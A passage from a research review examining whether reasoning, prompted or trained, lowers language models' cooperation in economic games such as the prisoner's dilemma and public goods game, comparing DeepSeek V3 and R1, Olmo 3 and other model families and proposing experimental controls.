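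Even in the trust game, the 93-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning on a single decision, because the two versions of Llama were responding to different histories. Without reasoning, both copies always cooperated, so the history contained only cooperation, while with reasoning it was full of defections.

*The Memory Curse* also reports an experiment that kept the reasoning prompt but replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Llama then cooperated in 97.4% of decisions, almost as often as it did without reasoning. Most of the 93-point fall therefore seems to come from early defections that stayed in the record and led to more defections. That is still an effect of letting both players reason, and it matters to anyone who runs groups of such models. But it is a different estimand from the effect of reasoning on one choice with the prompt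 held fixed, which Li and Shirado measured in GPT-4o.

### Is prompted reasoning like trained reasoning?

Asking GPT-4o for fifteen reasoning steps lowered its contributions by 63 points, most of the 76-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 in the same game. Reasoning may be why o1 contributes less, with prompting reproducing most of that effect, but the two models could also have reached similar rates for different reasons.

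An ordinary model has usually had less training than a reasoning model in writing traces that lead to correct answers, so its steps may resemble a good explanation but contribute less to the answer. The researcher also decides how many steps it writes, whereas a reasoning model can continue until it is ready to answer. A model that has to fill in a list of five steps therefore has less opportunity to go back and change an earlier conclusion.

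*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of choices between risky options, found that asking models for an explanation shifted their choices. It also found two distinct groups of models. Reasoning models tended to choose the option with the highest expected payoff, while conversational models' choices depended more on how the researchers presented the options. Asking a conversational model for an explanation can therefore change its choices without making it behave like a reasoning model. The two groups also differ in their base models and other training, so trained reasoning may not explain the difference in their choices.

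*Corrupted by Reasoning* also suggests that the two kinds of reasoning can differ. In its experiments, GPT-4o never free-rode, even though it wrote out its reasons first, while o1-preview often free-rode. The repeated game and the option of punishment may have helped GPT-4o keep contributing.

A large effect of prompting in GPT-4o therefore doesn't tell us how o1 would behave if it could answer without thinking.

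### Controls that would help

Researchers could separate the effect of reasoning from the other changes by comparing the request to reason with requests that change the prompt and the reply in similar ways. Neither Li and Shirado's GPT-4o experiment nor the comparison in *The Memory Curse* included such requests.

| What the model writes | What a fall in cooperation would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only its choice, in JSON | The format lowers cooperation |
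| Filler as long as the reasoning, then its choice | Extra length or computation lowers it |
| The rules in its own words, then its choice | Attention to the rules and payoffs is enough |
| Every player's payoff for each outcome, then its choice | Analysis lowers it without any mention of self-interest |
| Its choice, then its reasons | Expecting to give reasons lowers it |

Filler is the oldest of these controls. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced models' reasoning with strings of dots to test whether reasoning improves answers only because a longer text gives the model more computation before it answers. The strings were up to as long as the longest of 100 sampled chains of thought.

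More recent work shows that filler can help models solve problems. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%, and that of Kimi K2, another open model, from 18.4% to 36.4%. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer, where the model could use the extra positions to work on the problem. In a cooperation game, a model might use them to work out that keeping its points pays more. So if filler lowered cooperation, the model might have reasoned without writing its reasoning down. If only written steps lowered cooperation, their content would probably be responsible.

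*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), a study of how models persuade each other, adds two more controls. Besides replacing a model's thinking text with padding, the researchers replaced it with one repeated conclusion sentence, and with another model's thinking about the same question. They matched the padding and the repeated sentence to the original's length in tokens. In a public goods game, repeating "I will contribute" or "I will keep my points" would show how far the model's choice simply follows a conclusion in its thinking text.

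Researchers can also separate the effect of an instruction to think from the effect of the task. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models wrote more reasoning when they had to match or avoid other players' choices than when they just picked an option. But only the matching and avoiding prompts told models to "think thoroughly", so the researchers repeated the simple version with the same instruction. Most models wrote slightly more, but still far less than in the strategic versions, so the instruction alone didn't explain the difference. A similar check on GPT-4o would take Li and Shirado's prompt and add a general request to think carefully, without setting a number of steps.

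Researchers who specify the reasoning steps also decide what the model thinks about, so the choice of steps needs its own comparison. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) used Social Chain-of-Thought, a prompt that asks a model to predict its opponent's choice before making its own. An earlier study had improved models' performance in economic games this way, according to the paper. In a one-shot public goods game, a prediction can't change which action earns the player more, but a model might contribute its share if it predicts that the other three will contribute. If GPT-4o contributed more after predicting the others' choices than after five steps of its own, with the format and length held the same, the fall that Li and Shirado found would depend on what GPT-4o reasoned about, not only on whether it reasoned.

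## What can DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 tell us?

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 started from the same base model, so differences in size or pre-training can't explain why one cooperates more than the other. But their post-training differs in more than reasoning, and V3 learned partly from the output of an R1 model. The results also conflict, since R1 cooperated less than V3 in Li and Shirado's one-shot games but slightly more in Affonso's repeated games.

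The shared base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 and R1 both started with whatever it learned about sharing and free-riding. DeepSeek also published the weights of both models, so anyone can rerun an old experiment on the same models. Researchers who study GPT-4o and o1 can do this only for as long as OpenAI offers those models.

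### How DeepSeek trained V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two stages of post-training. In the first, the developers fine-tuned V3-Base on 1.5 million examples. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the answers and people checked them.

For mathematics, code and logic, the developers used "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model" to help produce V3's training data. Its answers were accurate but too long and badly formatted, so the developers trained a specialist model for each subject on a mixture of the original answers and R1's. During reinforcement learning, each specialist learned to combine the two styles. The specialists then wrote answers, and the developers selected the good ones to train V3. They wanted V3 to be as accurate as R1 while giving shorter answers.

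The second stage was reinforcement learning. The developers rewarded V3 for correct answers to checkable problems and used a separate reward model to score its other answers. For open-ended questions, they also used V3's own votes on its answers, guided by written principles.

V3 therefore had some reasoning training, both from examples and from rewards. When the developers trained V2.5 on the R1-derived examples, its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its average answer grew from 769 to 1,510 tokens. V3 may also have learned to work through problems in its visible answers.

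### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a longer process:

1. **R1-Zero.** The developers trained V3-Base with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding only correct answers and the required format.
2. **Cold start.** R1-Zero wrote solutions to thousands of problems. The developers kept the correct, readable ones and had people rewrite some of the reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The developers fine-tuned a model on these examples.
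3. **First reinforcement learning.** This model trained on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping its reasoning in one language.
4. **Further fine-tuning.** The model from step 3 generated about 600,000 correct reasoning examples. The developers added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, and reused some of V3's fine-tuning data for these.
5. **Final alignment.** A second round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. Rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness applied only in the last 400.

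*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that for the fourth step, the developers went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the 800,000 examples, rather than continuing from the weights produced by the third step. The early reinforcement learning therefore influenced the released R1 only through the examples it helped to produce.

V3 and R1 have more similar training histories than you would expect from their labels. DeepSeek made both by fine-tuning V3-Base on examples that a reasoning model helped to write, then using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and preferred answers. The clearest difference is that R1 learned from long thinking traces and V3 from shorter answers.

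### What the pair leaves uncontrolled

R1 and V3 also differ in training that has little to do with reasoning. DeepSeek's benchmark scores show how much the final stage of training changed R1. The benchmarks include AIME, a mathematics competition, and AlpacaEval, which measures how often a language model judge prefers a model's replies to a reference model's.

| Benchmark | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 before final alignment | R1 |
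|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 70.0% | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The final alignment stage raised R1's AlpacaEval score by 25.5 percentage points and its AIME score by only 1.7. A stage that improves the appeal of replies much more than mathematics could also change how generous a model is. If R1 shares less than V3, the cause could be this stage, the different fine-tuning examples or the reasoning training.

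The developers also shaped R1's style of thinking by hand. For the non-reasoning examples, they asked for traces that begin with an analysis of who the user is and what the user needs, including unstated needs. R1 might think differently about a partner in a game if it had learned only from rewards for correct answers.

The two models also influenced each other. An R1 model helped to produce V3's training data, so V3 is a control that has already received some of the treatment. V3 then helped to train the released R1 by polishing the cold-start examples, judging whether some answers were correct, and choosing between pairs of replies to create the data for R1's helpfulness reward.

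If the R1-derived data lowered V3's cooperation, comparing the two models would understate the effect of reasoning training. Suppose a version of V3 without this data would contribute to a public good in 60% of runs, the actual V3 contributes in 23%, and R1 never does. The comparison would show a fall of 23 percentage points, although the full effect would be 60 points. We don't know whether this happened, because nobody has trained a V3 without the R1-derived data.

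Finally, both cooperation studies compared R1 with a thinking trace to V3 without one, so any difference they found combines the effects of the training and the thinking.

### Li and Shirado's results

Li and Shirado ran both models 100 times on each of their six games.

| Measure | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated, of 100 | 3 | 0 |
| Public goods: contributed, of 100 | 23 | 0 |
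| Dictator: mean share given | 48.8% | 27.6% |
| Ultimatum: mean lowest acceptable share | 10.0% | 21.9% |
| Second-party: punished, of 100 | 90 | 79 |
| Third-party: punished, of 100 | 95 | 100 |

We can learn almost nothing from the prisoner's dilemma about whether R1 cooperates less, because V3's cooperation rate could fall by only 3 percentage points. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.25 for the difference. The fall in the public goods game is too large to be chance, but V3's low starting rate limited its size too. The dictator game provides the best evidence of the three, since V3 gave nearly half its points and could have given far fewer. R1 gave 21 points fewer than V3, a difference of about 35 standard errors.

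R1 was still far from selfish in the dictator game. The standard deviation of its 100 gifts was only 4.2 points, which is too small for more than 2 of them to have been zero. Yet R1 kept everything in all 200 runs of the other two games. One explanation is that R1 is moderately generous, and the dictator game is the only one of the three that allows a moderate gift. R1 also demanded more than V3 in the ultimatum game, which a purely selfish player would not do.

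V3's behaviour is stranger. It cooperated in only 3 of 100 runs of the prisoner's dilemma, while the other four ordinary models each cooperated in at least 95. Yet V3 gave away nearly half its points in the dictator game, where a gift is worth only half as much to the partner as in the prisoner's dilemma. A habit of choosing the second option can't explain V3's defection, because it chose the first option in 90 runs of one two-option punishment game and 95 runs of the other.

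V3 may have defected because it had learned to analyse problems like a reasoning model, or because it wrote out an analysis in its free-text reply. If V3 cooperated more when forced to answer with only a letter, the original experiment probably compared two models that were both reasoning.

### Affonso's results

Affonso found a small difference in the other direction, averaged over ten cooperation games. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

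| Cooperation rate | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 31.0% (27.8–34.3) | 36.6% (33.5–39.8) |
| After the partner cooperated | 54.8% | 50.7% |
| After the partner defected | 8.8% | 22.8% |

If we treat the plays as independent, the overall difference is 5.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 10.2. R1 cooperated more on average because of how it responded to defection. After a partner cooperated, R1 was slightly less likely than V3 to cooperate, but after a partner defected, it was more than twice as likely to cooperate.

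R1's partners were also somewhat more cooperative. In the rounds counted in the lower two rows, they had just cooperated 53% of the time, compared with 46% for V3's partners. They may have been responding to R1's own cooperation, or the two models may have met different partners. The second is possible because the tables count 328 plays of the cooperation games for V3 and 283 for R1, although the design was meant to give both the same schedule. If R1's partners had cooperated as often as V3's, R1 would still have cooperated about 6 percentage points more than V3 in these rounds, but this adjustment doesn't correct for a different mix of games.

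V3 and R1 have different weights, so the 5.6-point difference between them does not measure the effect of turning thinking on. The comparisons of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off and on do measure it, and Affonso presents V3 and R1 alongside them as the standard and thinking variants of one model.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

The most obvious explanation is that Li and Shirado's games had a single decision, while Affonso's usually had ten rounds. R1 might keep its points when cooperation earns it nothing, but cooperate when a partner can respond in later rounds.

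R1's reasoning in another repeated game fits this explanation. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had models play ten rounds of a trust game. Each round, the model received $10 and chose how much to send to a partner. The software tripled that amount, and the partner, a simple program, returned a fixed share of it. When told to maximise profit, R1 first reasoned that it should "send $0 in all rounds". It then considered sending a small amount to "test the waters", and sending more if the partner returned some of it.

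R1's earnings suggest that it did something like this. They imply that R1 sent an average of about $7 a round to a partner that returned half, and about $0.70 to one that returned nothing. o1-mini earned what a player who never sends anything would earn. In a published excerpt, it treated the ten-round game as one-shot. Li and colleagues did not test V3, so their results can't show whether R1 trusts more than V3 does.

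Affonso's results fit less well. A selfish player who knows that the tenth round is the last should defect in it. Cooperation by Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 54% in round nine to zero in round ten, whereas Affonso describes R1's cooperation as flat throughout. R1 also cooperated after more than a fifth of its partners' defections, which is hard to explain if it was carefully pursuing points. Repetition may partly explain R1's cooperation, but R1 doesn't seem to have simply worked out when cooperating would earn it more points.

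Li and Shirado described the options in words such as "give" and "keep", while Affonso used neutral letters and listed the payoffs. R1 never cooperated under Li and Shirado's wording, even though we might expect "give" to encourage generosity if the wording mattered.

Temperature may have mattered more. Affonso ran every model at 1.0, but DeepSeek's usage notes recommend about 0.6 for R1. A higher temperature could make R1's choices less consistent. Random choices between two options push a low cooperation rate up towards 50% and weaken a model's response to what its partner did. R1 differed from V3 in both ways. Rerunning R1 at 0.6 would show whether temperature was responsible.

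Neither study says which version of the DeepSeek models it used. DeepSeek released a new V3 in March 2025 and a new R1 in May, and both were available when Affonso ran the games. The new V3 had the same base, but its revised post-training used reinforcement learning methods from R1. If Affonso used the new V3, the two models in that comparison had even more similar training. The model names alone don't identify the version. For example, *RLCascadeRouter* (2026), a paper on choosing between models, uses "DeepSeek-R1" for the May version.

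Li and Shirado used the DeepSeek models through Together AI, and Affonso used them through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other companies. Hosts can run the same weights at different numerical precision or with different default settings. These differences could shift either model's cooperation rate, but we have no evidence that they did. Researchers could remove this uncertainty by running the published weights on their own machines.

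V3 cooperated only 3% of the time in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, so R1's rate could not have been much lower. It could have been higher, as it was in Affonso's games, but R1 never cooperated. V3's low rate therefore can't explain why R1 cooperated more than V3 in one study and less in the other.

Affonso's public dataset could narrow down these explanations without new experiments. The first round of each game is the closest match to a one-shot game, because the model has not yet seen its partner act. If R1 cooperated less than V3 in the first round and more later, repetition would be the likely cause. The dataset also includes a dictator game, which could show whether R1 again gives less than V3 under a different prompt and host.

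### Later DeepSeek models

In August 2025, DeepSeek released the hybrid model V3.1. *RLCascadeRouter* describes its update, V3.1-Terminus, as a hybrid too. Researchers can therefore study thinking in a DeepSeek model without comparing two sets of weights. The gossip experiment did this with V3.1.

But V3.1 can't replace V3 as the ordinary model in a comparison with R1. Its weights have been through reasoning training, even when thinking is off. DeepSeek also pre-trained its base further, so V3.1 doesn't have the same base as R1, while V3 does.

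### What R1-Zero would add

The cleanest test of reasoning training in this family would compare R1-Zero with V3-Base. DeepSeek published the weights of both, and they differ only in that R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning to give correct, properly formatted answers. That training used no conversational examples, no data from V3 and no rewards for helpfulness. Neither Li and Shirado nor Affonso tested R1-Zero.

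If R1-Zero contributed much less often than V3-Base, training on checkable problems would be enough to reduce cooperation. If the two contributed equally often but R1 contributed less, the likely causes would be the examples and preference rewards that DeepSeek added later. Also testing V3 would show how much its own post-training had changed how often it contributes, compared with V3-Base.

The experiment would have some practical problems. V3-Base continues text and has not learned to answer questions as an assistant, so the researchers would need to give both models the template that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. This template presents the prompt as a conversation in which the assistant thinks before answering. R1-Zero also sometimes mixes languages and follows instructions poorly. On a test of precise instructions, it met the requirements in 46.6% of prompts, compared with 83.3% for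 R1. Many replies might contain no clear choice, and dropping them could bias the result.

### Other pairs with a shared base

*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025) tested V3, V3 with prompted chain-of-thought, and R1. The prompted condition is useful because it adds written reasoning without changing V3's weights. However, the study measured how many steps ahead the models reason about other players, not how often they cooperate. Its finding that R1 did especially well in cooperative and mixed-motive games therefore refers to depth of reasoning rather than generosity.

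DeepSeek also made smaller reasoning models by fine-tuning other companies' models on R1's output. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists versions based on Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on these models, so comparing each one with the model it was fine-tuned from would isolate the effect of learning from R1's examples.

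R1-Distill-Llama-70B may be the most useful of these for cooperation research. DeepSeek made it from the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B with a single round of fine-tuning, whereas V3 and R1 were trained separately from the same base model. Even the Llama pair would not isolate reasoning perfectly, because about a fifth of the 800,000 fine-tuning examples were not reasoning data.

Li and colleagues included R1-Distill-Llama-70B in their trust game. When told to maximise profit, it earned 91% of the possible total with a partner that returned half, almost the same as R1's 90%. The two models have different bases, so training on R1's examples may have led the smaller one to trust in this way. But the researchers did not test the ordinary Llama, which might have played the same way without that training.

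## Can the effect of reasoning training be separated from the effect of thinking?

Researchers could separate the two effects by testing a model before and after reasoning training, with and without thinking each time. Nobody appears to have published this full experiment on cooperation. Partial versions exist, but their results conflict. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, cooperation fell sharply in one family of models and barely changed in another.

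### The two-by-two design

The design has four cells. As before, w₀ stands for the weights without reasoning training and w₁ for the weights with it. The prompt is the same in all four cells, so the notation omits it.

| | Answers at once | Thinks first |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning training | Y(w₀, off) | Y(w₀, on) |
| With reasoning training | Y(w₁, off) | Y(w₁, on) |

Going down a column gives the training effect, and going across a row gives the thinking effect. The design also gives their interaction, which is the difference that training makes to the thinking effect:

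**Interaction** = [Y(w₁, on) − Y(w₁, off)] − [Y(w₀, on) − Y(w₀, off)]

The table gives invented cooperation rates for two imaginary families of models, with the effects in percentage points.

| Invented example | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Without training, answers at once | 80% | 80% |
| Without training, thinks first | 75% | 75% |
| With training, answers at once | 70% | 5% |
| With training, thinks first | 20% | 5% |
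| Thinking effect without training | −5 | −5 |
| Thinking effect with training | −50 | 0 |
| Training effect, answering at once | −10 | −75 |
| Training effect, thinking first | −55 | −70 |
| Interaction | −45 | +5 |

In family A, cooperation is 60 points lower when the reasoning model thinks than when the ordinary model answers without thinking. Training alone lowers cooperation by 10 points and thinking alone by 5. The other 45 points appear only when a model has had the training and also thinks, so we can't divide the whole gap between the two causes. In family B the gap is 75 points, but a researcher who only switched the reasoning model's thinking on and off would find no effect.

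Measuring the interaction between training and thinking takes twice as many runs as measuring either effect with the same precision. With 100 runs in each cell, the interaction's standard error can reach 10 percentage points, compared with about 7 for a training or thinking effect.

Whether training changes the effect of thinking also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose thinking lowers cooperation from 90% to 75% before training and from 50% to 25% after it. The fall is 10 percentage points larger after training, but thinking divides the odds of cooperating by three in both cases. Publishing all four rates lets readers check both scales.

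### Filling the four cells

The two cells without reasoning training are easier to fill, because researchers can force an ordinary model to answer at once or prompt it to reason first. They can also give the reasoning model the same instruction to reason, so that the wording doesn't differ between the rows.

Getting a reasoning model to answer without thinking first is harder. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) did this by filling the model's thinking block with only "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" and having the model continue from there. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning a Qwen model on R1's output, and compared it with Qwen's own ordinary version.

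On two sets of theorem-proving problems, the distilled model did about as well with the block filled in as when it thought normally, and far better than the ordinary Qwen. Its training had therefore changed what it could do even without a normal thinking trace. But the model still wrote out a solution after the block, and on a coding benchmark its replies were hardly shorter than usual, so researchers using a cooperation game would also need to force a one-letter answer.

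Hybrid models have the same problem, although their developers trained them to accept an empty thinking block. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per competition mathematics problem with thinking off and 11,394 with it on. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the off mode of such models as a softened form of thinking. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models told to skip thinking sometimes start thinking again anyway, with or without writing another marker to end it.

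A model that has always thought before answering may also behave oddly when it can't. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) gave empty thinking blocks to the reasoning versions of Olmo 3. Accuracy fell on every kind of checkable task they list, by 8% to 32%. If a model given an empty thinking block keeps its points in a public goods game, it may have misunderstood the rules. Asking it to state the payoffs in a separate run would help rule this out.

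Training can also change how well an empty block suppresses thinking. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with thinking off. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, and its average reply grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" became ten times as common. The researchers found a small set of attention heads (components that draw information from earlier text) that keep the model in non-thinking mode by reading the empty block. Much of the change from training passed through these same heads, so the same block may suppress thinking less after training.

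Liu and Honavar offer a way around this problem. They reversed the trained models' internal shift towards the thinking mode while the models answered with thinking off. This removed an average of 54.5% of the accuracy the models had gained from training. Researchers studying cooperation could do the same to a reasoning model with thinking off. If the model then cooperated more, hidden thinking would be a likely cause of its earlier defection.

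The last requirement is a pair of models from before and after reasoning training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the weights from every stage of training, which allows several comparisons:

- **The reasoning version before and after its final reinforcement learning.** This isolates the last stage, but both models have already learned from about 2.3 million examples with thinking traces.
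- **The base model and RL-Zero.** RL-Zero models went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, with separate versions for mathematics, code, following instructions and a mixture. Comparing the mathematics version with the base would isolate training on mathematics problems.

Olmo 3's developers deliberately included thinking traces late in pre-training, so even the base model has already been trained on them. Measuring the effect of a model's first exposure to traces would require earlier checkpoints, which the developers also released.

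### Cooperation before and after training

No published study seems to have measured cooperation in Olmo 3's reasoning or RL-Zero versions, or to have compared a distilled R1 model with the model it came from. The closest evidence is from *Coopshift*, in which Liu and colleagues tested seven model families at three stages of training. In the games described here, the models wrote a rationale before choosing, so the results show a training effect in models that reason briefly, but not what those models would do if they answered immediately.

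Results differ widely between families, which the averages across families don't show. The table gives each family's contribution rate in the public goods game, averaged over four payoff settings, when models could see up to 40 past rounds.

| Family | Last stage of training | Base | After fine-tuning on examples | After last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 99% | 36% | 4% |
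| SmolLM2 | Preferences | 100% | 38% | 36% |
| Tülu 3 | Preferences | 98% | 38% | 30% |
| Zephyr | Preferences | 48% | 54% | 89% |
| InternLM2 | Human feedback | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | Human feedback | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| Olmo 3 (Instruct) | Preferences | 10% | 7% | 13% |

Contributions from DeepSeekMath, a 2024 model specialised in mathematics, fell from 99% to 36% with fine-tuning on examples, then to 4% in the last stage of training. The first fall is not clear evidence that training on mathematics destroys cooperation, because contributions from SmolLM2 and Tülu 3 fell by almost the same amount after general fine-tuning. Only the second fall was unusual, since no other family's contributions fell by more than 12 points in the last stage.

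The high starting rates may not reflect generosity either. SmolLM2's base model chose the cooperative option at least 99% of the time in all five games where every player faces the same two options. But in the traveler's dilemma, where high claims are the cooperative ones, it claimed close to the minimum. A model that always picked the first option would produce both results if the prompts listed cooperation first and claims in ascending order. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught some models to respond to the content of the game rather than made them less generous.

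DeepSeekMath also remained cooperative in some games. In an assurance game, where contributing is the better choice if enough others contribute, it contributed 75% of the time after reinforcement learning, down from 82%. In the traveler's dilemma, its average claim, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 32 in the base model to 69 after fine-tuning and stayed there.

Liu and colleagues followed Nemotron-Cascade, which NVIDIA built on a Qwen3 base model, through four more training stages. This allowed them to estimate separately the effect of training on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The rates below are averaged across the same five games: the public goods game, the three-player prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game, a shared-resource game and a volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone.

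| After this stage | One-shot games | Repeated games, 40 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.4% | 46.0% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Human feedback | 55.9% | 38.6% |
| Following instructions | 67.1% | 53.1% |
| Mathematics | 65.8% | 54.2% |
| Programming | 61.4% | 53.4% |
| Software repair | 62.4% | 52.0% |

In Nemotron-Cascade, training on mathematics lowered cooperation by 1.3 points in one-shot games, with a standard error of about 1 point, and raised it by 1.1 points in repeated games. In DeepSeekMath, the mathematics stage lowered the five-game average in repeated play by about 22 points. The effect may have been smaller in Nemotron-Cascade because it had already learned from reasoning examples during fine-tuning, which left less for the mathematics stage to change.

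In one-shot games, the training stages least related to reasoning raised Nemotron-Cascade's cooperation most. Training from human feedback added 16 points, and training to follow instructions added 11. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the developers' report, says they ran the instruction stage only with thinking off. Training can therefore change cooperation substantially even when the model writes no thinking trace during it.

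*Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) trained a small distilled R1 model to reason about economics problems, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy on such problems rose from 48.3% to 63.0%, and it chose equilibrium strategies more often in games it had not trained on. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The only equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Training on problems with right answers can therefore carry over to games, but economics problems may teach game theory directly, which most mathematics problems don't.

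*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning made models do worse on safety benchmarks. Other reasoning data had less consistent effects. One small OLMo model scored 4 to 5 points higher on one of the benchmarks after training on logic or common-sense problems. These benchmarks test responses to harmful requests, and a model that complies with more of those requests doesn't necessarily share fewer points in a cooperation game.

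### Have reasoning traces changed ordinary models?

Tewolde and colleagues speculate that recent models may defect in one-shot games even without reasoning because developers now train ordinary models on reasoning traces too. An ordinary model might then have learned the conclusions that reasoning models tend to reach, and give them without reasoning first.

If this is right, cooperation should fall when reasoning traces are added to a model's training data, even if the model has to answer immediately. Ordinary models trained without traces should keep cooperating, however recent they are. Models trained on traces should defect even when nobody tells them to maximise their points.

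DeepSeek-V3 fits these predictions best. It learned partly from an R1 model's output, and Li and Shirado found that it cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, although their prompt set no goal. But V3 cooperated much more in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where it contributed an average of 14 of its 20 tokens in a repeated game that allowed punishment. V3 may therefore have learned to follow incentives rather than simply to defect.

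The base models in *Coopshift* offer some further support. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma with 40 rounds visible, the base models of Olmo 3 and Qwen3, both from 2025, cooperated in about 2% and 1% of decisions. The five older base models cooperated in 42% to nearly 100%. The two newer models contributed in at least 96% of decisions in the assurance game, so they were not defecting regardless of the game. We know that Olmo 3's base model was trained on thinking traces. But newer base models also differ from older ones in the rest of their training data, and some of the older ones may have just been picking the first option.

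Other results count against the hypothesis. With thinking off, Qwen3-30B cooperated in all 100 of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas and gave away exactly half its points in every dictator game. They probably used the hybrid version, which had been through extensive reasoning training. Nemotron-Cascade's contributions in the public goods game rose from 16% to 53% after it was fine-tuned on examples that included reasoning. Cooperation in Affonso's study ranged from 1.5% to 71.5% across models, which is hard to explain by a cause that all modern models share.

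A simpler explanation for Tewolde and colleagues' result is that they told the models to maximise their own points. Considerations such as social welfare or trust appeared in none of the written reasoning they examined, except for a few replies by Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on. We would expect this from models that pursue the goal they are given, whether or not they were trained on reasoning traces.

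The instruction can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o received it too and still cooperated about half the time. In *The Memory Curse*, Llama-4-Scout, a 2025 model, was told to maximise its long-run payoff, yet it cooperated in every prisoner's dilemma and public goods decision when it answered directly and could see no past rounds. Newer models may differ in how well they follow such an instruction, or in how quickly they identify which action satisfies it. Rerunning Gemini 3 Flash on the same games with the instruction removed, and still without reasoning, would show how much of its defection the instruction causes.

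Changes in alignment training, the part of post-training that shapes a model's manner and values, could also explain the result. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and their aligned versions predicted people's choices in games. The aligned versions predicted better in one-shot textbook games, and the base models predicted better in most games with several rounds. The researchers conclude that alignment biases models towards the solutions that game theory prescribes. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that solution is defection, so alignment could lower cooperation even without reasoning traces. However, the models in this study were predicting people's choices, which is a different task from making their own.

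*Social Priors* (2026) shows that training on social material can change how a model plays. In a trust game where it could send up to $10, an OLMo model sent a stranger $2.30 on average. It sent $3.40 after prosocial training and $1.10 after antisocial training. Developers revise this kind of training between model generations and rarely publish enough detail for anyone to separate its effects from those of reasoning traces.

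### Why a thinking toggle could miss the effect

A thinking toggle compares only the two rates in the bottom row of the design. If both rates fall by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same and the comparison misses the fall. This nearly happens in the invented family B.

Karouzos and colleagues found a case of this in a behaviour other than cooperation. They measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary in meaning, on a scale where 0 means all the answers are the same. Olmo 3's base model scored 0.32 and its final reasoning version scored 0.12. Giving the reasoning version an empty thinking block did not bring the variety back. A researcher who only turned thinking on and off would have concluded that reasoning has no effect on variety, even though post-training had removed more than half of it.

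Most of the loss of variety came when the developers fine-tuned the model on examples with thinking traces. The RL-Zero models, which skipped that stage, kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. If the same were true of cooperation, a model's defection would come mainly from this fine-tuning rather than from rewards for correct answers.

Turning thinking off could also have no effect because the model keeps reasoning in its visible reply. Forcing a one-letter answer would help to test this. If cooperation rose, the model had probably been reasoning in its reply. If it stayed low, the tendency to defect would more likely be in the weights, although a model can do some calculation without writing anything.

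Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in about 40% of decisions in Affonso's games whether it was thinking or not. Before its reasoning training, it might have cooperated in 80% or 10%. Anthropic has not released the earlier weights, so outside researchers can't measure the earlier rate.

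## Does the content of the reasoning drive the choice?

Nobody seems to have shown, in a cooperation game, that the arguments in a thinking trace cause the choice that follows. One study interrupted a reasoning model's thinking during a prisoner's dilemma. The model leaned towards cooperating at the start of its traces and towards defecting by the end, so it wasn't just justifying a choice it had already made. But the experiment did not test whether the arguments caused this shift.

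### Three explanations

If turning thinking on lowers a model's cooperation, there are at least three possible reasons:

- The argument changes the choice. For example, a sentence about the payoffs makes the model more likely to keep its points.
- The extra computation changes the choice. A longer reply gives the model more chances to work out the payoffs, whatever the text says.
- The model settles on a choice before it starts writing, or soon after, and the rest of the trace justifies it. Cooperation could still differ between the two modes if the marker that starts the thinking affects this early choice.

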